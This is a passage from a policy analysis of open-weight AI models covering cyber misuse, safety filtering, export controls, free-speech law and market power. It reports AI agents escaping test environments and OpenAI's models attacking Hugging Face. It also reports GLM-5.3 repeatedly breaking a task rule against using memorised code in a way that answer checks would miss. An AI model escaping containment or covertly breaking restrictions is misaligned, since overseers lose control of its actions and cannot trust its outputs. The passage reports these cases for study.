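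Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which this happened while users were adapting a model to their own work, sometimes without standard tests detecting it.

Researchers have had little success so far in training refusals that survive further training. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of several models with 6.9 billion weights each, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with earlier safeguards, and they were no worse at unrelated subjects.

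But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. That is why it was important for OpenAI to let its biology model browse the web. K3 is also about 400 times larger than the models in the experiment, and a larger model may be able to work out more of what its developer left out.

Filtering will probably do less to prevent hacking. Most AI developers have no commercial need for a model that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so they lose little by removing that knowledge. But attacking software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing it, so removing those skills would make the product worse.

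### Evidence from real attacks

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop, the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones.

Criminals use open models, so the marginal risk is probably above zero. But they also get into closed models, so a ban on open weights would push some of them to the resellers instead of stopping them. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. For now, the added harm seems to come mainly from the number of attacks, and it probably falls hardest on organisations with poor security.

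Price is one reason attackers would choose a less capable open model. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $1,000, someone could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model gets less far into a network, but a criminal who does not care which business to rob can keep trying until they find one that is poorly secured.

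Other incidents are harder to interpret. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. Many open-source agents can run on closed models as well as open ones, so the label alone doesn't show whether the attack used an open model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because little had changed in the month since Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A few weeks later, in what some people called "Black October", a rush of disclosures revealed critical flaws in widely used software, such as the programming platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier claim but is now nervous about it and doubts that "fine" was the right word. Lambert still expects open models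 to speed up an existing problem and lead to much expensive repair work, but does not expect them to cripple public infrastructure.

The October disclosures do not establish how much danger open release adds. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that are disclosed, and nobody has shown how many of these flaws people found with open models. A month was also too short to declare GLM-5.3 harmless, since criminals need time to build new tools around a model.

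Incident reports probably undercount the misuse of open models, because no provider sees what people do with a private copy. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy could do the most to change organised cybercrime, because gangs could run teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in without a provider watching. If Saxe is right, the number of published cases could stay low while the harm grows.

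### What openness gives defenders and researchers

The best-documented case of defence with an open model is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 during the July break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

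The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on speed. The attacks worked because Mozilla's repairs had not yet reached users, so faster updates would have helped, but a better model for finding flaws would not. Delangue's argument is stronger where defenders can act before anyone attacks. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported Z.ai's claim that it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old.

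Those figures come from the developer and do not show how many flaws anyone has since repaired. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more flaws with a closed model, but it admitted only organisations that Anthropic had chosen. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Open release benefits a volunteer who maintains a program that thousands of companies depend on but who would never have got into Project Glasswing.

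Open weights also make it easier to check a developer's claims. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers, and Irregular tested the same version of GLM-5.3 that anyone could download. AISI and CAISI first assessed K3 before Moonshot had published the weights, and they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the company hosted the model. Testers can measure a closed model's full abilities only if the company gives them a version without the outer safeguards.

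Some safety research is impossible without the weights, and AISI has a team that depends on them. To find out whether a model is concealing something, a researcher may need to examine or alter its internal activity. A laboratory could invite selected outsiders to do this on a closed model, but they would be limited to questions the laboratory was willing to have studied. Nobody has quantified this benefit in a way comparable to a count of break-ins, so a marginal risk assessment can easily leave it out.

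### Loss of control

In all the cases of misuse above, a person wanted to do harm. Loss of control is a different danger, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people running it. Closed models pose this danger too. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that within a few weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments.

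A ban on open weights would not have stopped OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face. The most capable models are closed, and their developers use them before anyone else does, so the first model that its operators cannot control will probably be a closed one. Filters that screen customers' requests do little to prevent harm that no customer asked for.

Open release does add to this danger in other ways. Thousands of people may run the same model, some without any containment, and nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to have a serious fault.

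GLM-5.3 already has a small fault of this kind. Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them, but forbade it to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly broke this rule and used the remembered code to reach the right answers. A tester who looked only at the answers would have missed the violation. Irregular advises organisations to check how reliably a model obeys such restrictions before they give it more access. An organisation that downloads a model will have to do this check itself.

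## Can governments stop model weights from spreading?

A model's weights are a file that is easy and cheap to copy. Even the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, stored at 4 bits each, take up about 1.4 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A government that wants to stop a model from spreading therefore has to control the computers that train it, its developer, its publication, the sites that host copies, the cloud companies that run them, or the users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

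### From training computers to users

The computers used for training are the easiest point to control, because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and very few companies make them. A government can require a licence to sell the chips, or make data centres report large training runs. American export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. But buyers can smuggle chips or rent them in another country, and developers can learn to train with fewer. Chip controls also don't stop the weights of an already trained model from spreading.

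A government can order a developer at home to test a model, guard the weights against theft, or keep them private, but it has much less power over a developer abroad. An analysis in Lawfare points out that a Chinese company released a new open model the day after the June directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Beijing could stop such releases, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that it was apparently considering restricting exports of Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Such a rule would probably keep more Chinese weights off the internet than any order from Washington.

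To stop model weights from spreading, an order against publication has to arrive before the first upload. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed pistol. People had already downloaded the plans about 100,000 times in two days, and other sites kept offering them.

An order to Hugging Face, an American company, could within hours make a model much harder to find, but it would not reach file-sharing networks or foreign sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Altered copies are also hard to recognise. A site can identify an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but saving the weights at a lower precision changes the hash. To catch altered copies, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test how each model behaves.

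Cloud companies matter more as models grow, because few people own enough chips to run one as large as K3. A government could forbid cloud companies to offer a particular model, or require them to check who their customers are. These rules should work fairly well against a service that sells K3's answers, because the host knows which model it is running. They work less well when a customer rents bare machines and installs private software, since the cloud company may see only that the chips are busy. Customers can also rent machines abroad, and they don't need a cloud company to run a model that fits on a laptop.

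The remaining option is to ban people from using a model. Ministries, banks and hospitals would mostly obey, because inspectors can visit them and they have a lot to lose. Criminal gangs would ignore the ban, and the police cannot find private copies without searching people's computers.

### The 2025 diffusion rule

American export rules cover technology and software as well as goods, but they exclude anything "published", meaning that the public can get it and pass it on without restriction. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The exclusion exists partly to protect free speech, according to the Harvard Law Review. As a result, export controls can apply when a company sends its model weights privately to one foreign customer but not when it publishes them for everyone, which is the paradox that gives *The Open-Weight Paradox* its title.

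The Commerce Department can narrow the exclusion. It did so in 2020 for files that let a machine produce certain gun parts, but it has never made a similar exception for model weights.

The US government came closest to controlling the spread of model weights in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last week. The rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also exempted the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had passed the threshold. This second exemption made sense because guarding a closed model achieves little when people can download a better one. It also meant that each strong open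 release, including a Chinese one, could free some American closed models from control.

Officials did not restrict open weights because they judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. The rule mainly covered chips. It placed few limits on close allies, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the existing restrictions on China. American developers that stored the weights of their best models abroad would have had to meet strict security conditions.

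Industry and several allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Companies did not yet have to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how well the control on closed weights would have worked. The control would not have applied to Chinese open models such as K3 or GLM-5.3.

### The November 2026 rule

The diffusion rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. On November 19, 2026, a new rule removed most of it, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule covers chips and the people who rent them. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, wants to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

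A seller now needs a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit in H100s is

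12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 758 chips

A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit speed could repeat the training of DeepSeek v3 in about four months, but would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit therefore allows the training of a modest model but not a frontier one.

The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one network across several buildings. It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt, but their suppliers must report the sales.

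| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Licence for exports of the most powerful | Category removed |
| Published weights | Free | Free |
| Chips | Worldwide licensing, with caps for most countries | Licences for listed countries and for data centres that rent significant computing to Chinese companies |
| What happened? | Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule | In force since November 19, 2026 |

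The new rule has a stronger legal basis than the June directive because it requires a licence for shipping chips, which is plainly an export, and not for using a model remotely. But Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals.

Under the rule, Chinese companies can still train on chips they already own, on Chinese chips and on smaller amounts of rented computing, and anyone can publish or download the results. The rule might even encourage companies to publish weights. Moonshot already gives weights away partly because it is short of chips, and a tighter supply would strengthen that reason. The most likely effect is that new Chinese models will arrive later or be less capable, but will spread just as freely once released.

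Stout wants the United States to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs. This criticism is persuasive for published weights but weaker for chips, since Moonshot's shortage suggests that the controls have had some effect, though they did not prevent K3.

### Is publishing weights protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is published. If publishing weights counts as speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint.

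The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program online, and officials told him to get a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and too few procedural limits. This is the most famous ruling in the field, but it is not a binding precedent because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

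In 2000, a second appeals court held that source code is protected speech. A third agreed in 2001 but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

Weights may deserve less First Amendment protection than source code. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people write code partly for other people to read, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. During the encryption disputes, supporters of the program PGP printed its source code in books, which volunteers in Europe scanned to rebuild the program. K3's weights would fill 560 million unreadable pages at 5,000 numbers a page.

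Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, argue that a chatbot's answers are not its makers' speech either, since it can say countless things that they neither know nor believe. Even if weights had some expressive content, Salib and colleagues expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under this test, a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. They compare a safety rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

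An essay in Lawfare takes the opposing view, arguing that language models are models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) also argues, regarding a model's outputs, that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails, and that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source.

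Barthold bases the editorial argument on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies arrange their users' posts. The case is weak support, because almost every Justice doubted whether the use of AI tools would count as protected speech in that setting, according to Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*. The argument also fits some parts of a model better than others. A developer who trains a chatbot to be blunt about politics has made something like an editorial choice, but it is much harder to see a model's ability to break into a browser as expressing an opinion.

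The right to receive information matters most for foreign models. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, could not itself rely on the First Amendment, but its American users could. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But in January 2025 it upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, mainly because the app collected Americans' data. A model running on an American's own computer does not have to send data to China, so the government would need a different justification for restricting it.

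Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open weights. The safest rule would probably target measured abilities, such as building working attacks. A rule against models that repeat Chinese propaganda would instead target ideas, and even Salib and colleagues accept that courts would strike down a law that stopped AI from criticising the government.

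### Licensing weights as if they were speech

Nobody knows whether the courts will treat model weights as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, therefore argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections from the start. This is a sensible precaution, because a court that later decided weights were speech could otherwise strike down the whole system.

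Two Supreme Court cases suggest which protections would be needed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about film censorship, the Court required a censor who wanted to ban a film to decide quickly, go to court and prove the case there. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), about permits for events in parks, the Court required less because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city needed clear standards and had to let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

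If judges treated a licence for weights like a park permit, the government could leave the burden of proof on the developer, as the MONITOR Act would, but it would have to publish its criteria, keep to a deadline, give reasons and allow a prompt appeal. If they applied the rules for film censorship instead, the government would have to bring the case and prove the danger, much as it would under Anthropic's draft bill. The informal American system of June 2026 had no published criteria, so it would have been hard to defend under either test.

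### What a ban would require

After K3's launch, American officials talked of restricting Chinese open models, partly in retaliation for distillation. The most discussed tool was the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Uren thought it almost certain that some Chinese technology companies would be added. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips and software, but it does not stop Americans from downloading weights the company has already published. Banning the models would therefore need another law.

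The nearest precedent is the ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the company from selling or updating its products in the United States. It did not punish people who kept using the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. A model keeps working without them, so to remove one from use, the government would have to forbid Americans, or at least companies, to run it.

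A ban on Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Suppose a hospital in Texas has adapted Alibaba's Qwen to summarise its records, but most of the model's abilities still come from Alibaba's training. DeepSeek has also published a version of Meta's Llama, an American model, that it trained on answers from its own R1. A ban that covered every model derived from a Chinese one would affect a large share of the models that small companies use, and a ban that covered only the original files would be easy to avoid.

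The hospital would need time to choose a replacement, adapt it and repeat the tests on patients' records, while a gang using the original model for fraud would keep its copy.

A ban on American open models would be easier to enforce, because the developers are within US jurisdiction, but foreign publishers could undo much of its effect. An August article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. Export controls on open models could also amount to a ban. An earlier Just Security essay notes that they would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse by Americans. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) similarly accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban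 everything that makes open models good.

That criticism goes too far if it applies to every requirement developers must meet before release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, would require Chinese models to pass the same safety tests as any others. Once a model's weights are public, testers can evaluate it without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If a model failed, the government could order American hosts and cloud companies to stop offering it. The order would be based on evidence about that model rather than its country of origin, though it would not affect people who already had private copies.

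Governments could also limit restrictions to the most worrying subjects. *Policy Approaches*, from the Commerce Department's NTIA, reports the argument that restricting certain models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design and obtain. Such a rule would affect far fewer people than a general ban. It would also come before the danger has spread as far as it has in software, because open models can already write working software attacks but have not yet shown a comparable ability in biology.

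### Delay, prevention and burden

Chip controls delay diffusion by making strong models slower and more expensive to train. Rules that keep an American model unpublished also delay it, but only until a developer not bound by American rules publishes an equally capable model. Based on the lag in hacking skills in 2026, a ban on publishing the best American model might delay diffusion by four to seven months. There would be no delay if the banned model were one that GLM-5.3 already matches. A delay of several months can be valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws.

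The only way to prevent model weights from spreading is to keep them secret, which means not publishing them and protecting them from theft. Secrecy stops the spread of only that model, and other developers may independently build one with the same ability. Every developer able to produce the capability would have to hold back to stop it from spreading, which today would require at least the American and Chinese governments to act together.

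Controls on copies already in circulation mainly burden lawful users. Orders to hosting sites and cloud companies are a partial exception, because they can keep a very large model from people who lack the chips to run it, at least until someone distils its abilities into a smaller one. Bans on private possession or use have the worst trade-off between burden and benefit, because they stop lawful users such as hospitals without stopping criminal gangs.

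## Who gains power, and who can innovate?

A rule can change who makes money from AI and who depends on whom, even if it does little to stop a criminal gang. Three kinds of power matter here. A company has market power when it can raise prices or change its terms because customers cannot easily leave. A government has power over companies and citizens when it can permit, forbid or monitor what they do. A country has power over another when it can cut off something the other needs.

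The US government showed its power over an American company when it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's models in June 2026, but the order also gave other countries a reason to avoid American AI. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* cites a Politico report that executives feared the order would undercut a federal programme to sell American AI abroad.

| Model | Companies over markets | Governments over companies and citizens | Countries over one another |
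|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Grows if small rivals cannot afford to comply | Grows most | Countries with frontier developers decide what the rest can get |
| Regulated access | Grows, since providers choose their customers | Grows if officials influence the choice | The provider's home country can cut off foreigners |
| Participatory oversight | Shrinks if decisions bind companies or the public owns the model | Moves from officials to citizens | Changes little, since assemblies rarely cross borders |
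| Permissionless building | Moves from model developers to owners of chips and data centres | Shrinks | Users keep the models they have but rely on foreign publishers for new ones |

### When an openness rule changes a release

Some laws reward openness, such as the EU's AI Act, which exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when such a reward changes what a developer does.

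Their model has two companies. The generalist makes a general-purpose model and chooses its openness, ω, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The specialist then adapts the model to a field such as medicine. A regulator has already set a threshold, θ, above which a model counts as open source, and a penalty, p, for staying below it. The penalty can be a fine or the cost of duties that open models escape. The generalist's profit is

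(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where the last term disappears if ω reaches θ. Here α₀ is the model's performance before the specialist adapts it, and α₁ is its performance afterwards, which also equals the revenue. The generalist gets a share δ of the revenue to the extent that the model is closed, and a reputational benefit ε to the extent that it is open. It also pays to prepare a release and to run the model for customers, at a rate c. The specialist improves a more open model more, because it is cheaper to adapt:

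α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2

Suppose that ε is 0.1, c is 0.01 and the companies split the revenue equally. The results depend on how good the model is and how much openness the rule demands:

| Starting performance | Openness required | Profit if closed, before any penalty | Profit if it complies | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.127 |
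| 1 | 0.5 | 0.490 | −0.150 | None works |

In the first case, a small penalty leads the generalist to open the model, and the specialist gains far more than the generalist loses. Qiu and colleagues let the two renegotiate the split, which can leave both better off. In the second case, the rule mainly moves money from the generalist to the specialist. In the third, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays any penalty up to 0.490, gaining nothing in return. Above that, it withdraws the model.

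The owner of a strong model can earn plenty without a specialist's help, so it gives up more by opening the model. This fits what OpenAI and Meta have done. OpenAI sells its best models and publishes weaker ones. Meta published Llama's weights through 2025 but did not publish those of Muse Spark when it released that model in 2026.

Kimi K3 fits less well, because Moonshot published it even though it was close to the frontier. But the decision also depends on c, the cost of running a model. Moonshot was short of chips, so it gave up less by letting others host K3. Scientific American reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model.

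The model leaves out misuse and treats more openness as generally good. It also has only one generalist, so it can't represent a company publishing its weights to hurt a rival.

### The openness trap

A developer can also respond to an openness rule by raising its prices. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study this using a theoretical model of three companies over two periods. An incumbent developer chooses a high or low usage fee and how open to make its AI model. A deployer builds a product on that AI model. In the second period, an entrant offers the deployer a rival AI model at the low fee.

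Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, but it also helps the deployer switch, because published tools and configurations work with the rival too. Experience with the incumbent's model has the opposite effect, since much of it would be useless elsewhere. The deployer stays if

k × Q₁ ≥ η₁

where η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period, Q₁ is the effort the deployer put into adapting the model, and k is the strength of this learning.

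The incumbent then has three sensible strategies. If learning is weak, it opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave ("Harvest"). If learning is stronger, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness so that the deployer stays ("Defend"). If learning is very strong, it charges the low fee and opens more, because heavy early use will tie the deployer to its model ("Dominate").

A rule requiring full openness changes nothing under Harvest and makes society better off under Defend. Under Dominate, it can make society worse off. The incumbent can no longer retain the deployer, so it has no reason to charge the low fee. If the early losses exceed the later gains from easier switching, the result is what Xu and colleagues call an "openness trap".

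In the paper's main illustration, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the very top of the range that the analysis covers. At k = 0.26, without the rule, the incumbent would choose an openness of 1.41 out of a possible 1.5 and a fee of 0.5. The rule adds only a little openness, but the fee rises to 2.5, the deployer's early effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and total welfare falls by about 3 per cent. At k = 0.25, just below the trap's range, the same rule raises welfare by about 6 per cent. Nobody has measured k for real companies, so the narrow range does not prove that the trap is rare.

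Two further assumptions make the trap look more likely than it probably is. The first is that the deployer can take none of its experience to the new model. If the deployer can take even part of that experience, the trap can disappear. The second is that the incumbent controls the price of using its own model. If the weights are published, other hosts could sell the same model for less, so a fivefold price rise would be hard to sustain.

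Xu and colleagues find that subsidies can backfire in a similar way. A small subsidy for the deployer's usage can benefit everyone, but if it moves the incumbent from Dominate to Defend, the incumbent raises its fee by more than the subsidy and makes the model less open. A government that subsidises AI adoption should therefore monitor what developers charge.

### Prices, entry and research

Open weights let several companies sell access to the same model, which should push its price towards the cost of running it. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models on OpenRouter cost about six times as much as open ones on average, yet handled about 80 per cent of the tokens. They estimated that average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent if customers switched wherever an open model was both cheaper and better. Open models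 have since taken most of OpenRouter's traffic.

Competition from open models may also bring down closed models' prices. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap open model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 per cent, and other Chinese companies followed. But better chips and software lower prices too, and no study has cleanly separated these causes.

Open weights have clearly helped people enter the market for adapted models. Xu and colleagues report that Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026. Schiffer (2026), in *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power*, puts the number above 200,000. Most are probably experiments rather than businesses. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* offers better evidence of serious use, describing an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States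 and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclosed their approach, 19 built on an open-weight model, 17 started from scratch and 4 did both.

Some developers who adapt others' models later become competitors. Many Chinese laboratories first built on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. AI researcher Andrew Ng argues in Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that open weights then helped knowledge spread quickly among Chinese companies.

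The best causal evidence on how access affects research comes from genetics. In the late 1990s, agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health made certain genetically engineered mice much easier for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that new researchers entered the field and explored more varied questions, while scientists kept creating new kinds of mice. Heidi Williams (2013) studied genes that the company Celera had sequenced first and temporarily kept under restrictive terms, and found that the restrictions reduced research and product development based on those genes by 20 to 30 per cent.

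Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American. He worries about the incentive to create new models. If anyone can sell a model the day after its release, the company that trained it may never recover the cost. The mouse study offers only weak reassurance here, because a frontier model costs far more to develop than a research mouse. Moonshot and Alibaba keep publishing models that are expensive to train, but they also sell hosting, and their government supports the practice. Openness is therefore more likely to speed up research that builds on existing models than to fund the next frontier model.

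### Licensing in other industries

Medicine has the longest experience with testing before release. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the change cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

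Licensing has also saved lives in midwifery, where its effects were easier to measure. American states and cities began requiring midwives to hold licences at different times in the early twentieth century. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared these places and found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 per cent.

The record on medical devices is less favourable. Ariel Stern (2017) found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the American regulator waited 34 per cent longer for approval than the next company. This delay was expensive, especially for a small company. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Parker Rogers studied types of device for which the regulator later relaxed its requirements. After the change, more firms entered the market, innovation increased and prices fell, with no measurable rise in serious injuries. Injuries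 from some devices fell, perhaps because manufacturers could no longer point to official approval and became more afraid of lawsuits.

American airlines used to need permission from two agencies. One checked whether their aircraft were safe, and the other, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided who could compete. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a scheduled domestic airline and granted none. Congress abolished this control over entry in 1978 but kept the safety checks. New airlines appeared, fares fell, and flying kept getting safer.

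The airline case transfers best to AI, because an AI regulator could also judge whether a model is safe without judging whether the market needs another developer. Applying the medical evidence to AI needs more care. A drug has a stated use, and a trial can count the patients it helps or harms, but no trial can measure all the benefits and harms of a model that writes both poetry and attack software. Lawsuits kept device makers careful because injured patients could find them, but people harmed by the misuse of an open model often can't find the person who misused it.

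Licensing's effect on market entry depends on which developers need a licence. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford a few million for testing, so a licence required only of frontier developers would deter few rivals. Requiring the same licence of everyone who fine-tunes a model would eliminate most of the 150,000 derivatives of Qwen.

### Who depends on whom

The Atlantic Council notes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. Schiffer reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year. This has led to a dispute over whether free weights make countries independent or lead them to rely on China.

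Some argue that open-weight models can make countries reliant on their suppliers, because a ministry that downloads a free model then pays for chips, cloud hosting, technical support and training, often from the company that published it. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with Huawei's approach to telephone networks and with Ethiopia, where Chinese companies built much of the national system. *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* (Cronin) argues that the further a country goes into such a system, the harder it is to leave.

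But weights are much easier to move than a telephone network. An operator that drops Huawei has to replace equipment across the country, while a ministry that dislikes Alibaba's cloud can run the same Qwen model on someone else's. Users can even outgrow the original supplier, as the Chinese laboratories that started with Llama did. Reliance probably comes mainly from the products around the model and from staff having learned only one system. Xu and colleagues call this learning k.

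Losing access would therefore hurt some countries more than others. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, foreign customers lost them the same day. Alibaba could not have cut off a company running its own copy of Qwen, unless that company rented its hosting from Alibaba.

The United States seeks the same kind of influence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that supplying the world's AI infrastructure would let the country see more of what others were developing and deny access to adversaries. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found that many other governments were building their own AI partly in case the United States restricted access or used their dependence as leverage. After the June order, the former official Saif Khan said in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would probably lean towards Chinese open-weight models, at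 least on the margin.

*Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that if Europe uses Chinese models uncritically, it replaces one dependency with another. Part of the worry is that censorship trained into Chinese models can spread with them, as Wang (2026) warns in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Users can retrain the weights to remove it, but a school that installs a free AI tutor built on such a model may never notice what is missing from its answers.

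### Is China closing the door?

Countries that use Chinese open-weight models depend on Beijing to keep allowing their release. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and called for early-warning systems to keep AI secure.

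By August, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a compromise forming. Under it, companies could freely release models with basic capabilities, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

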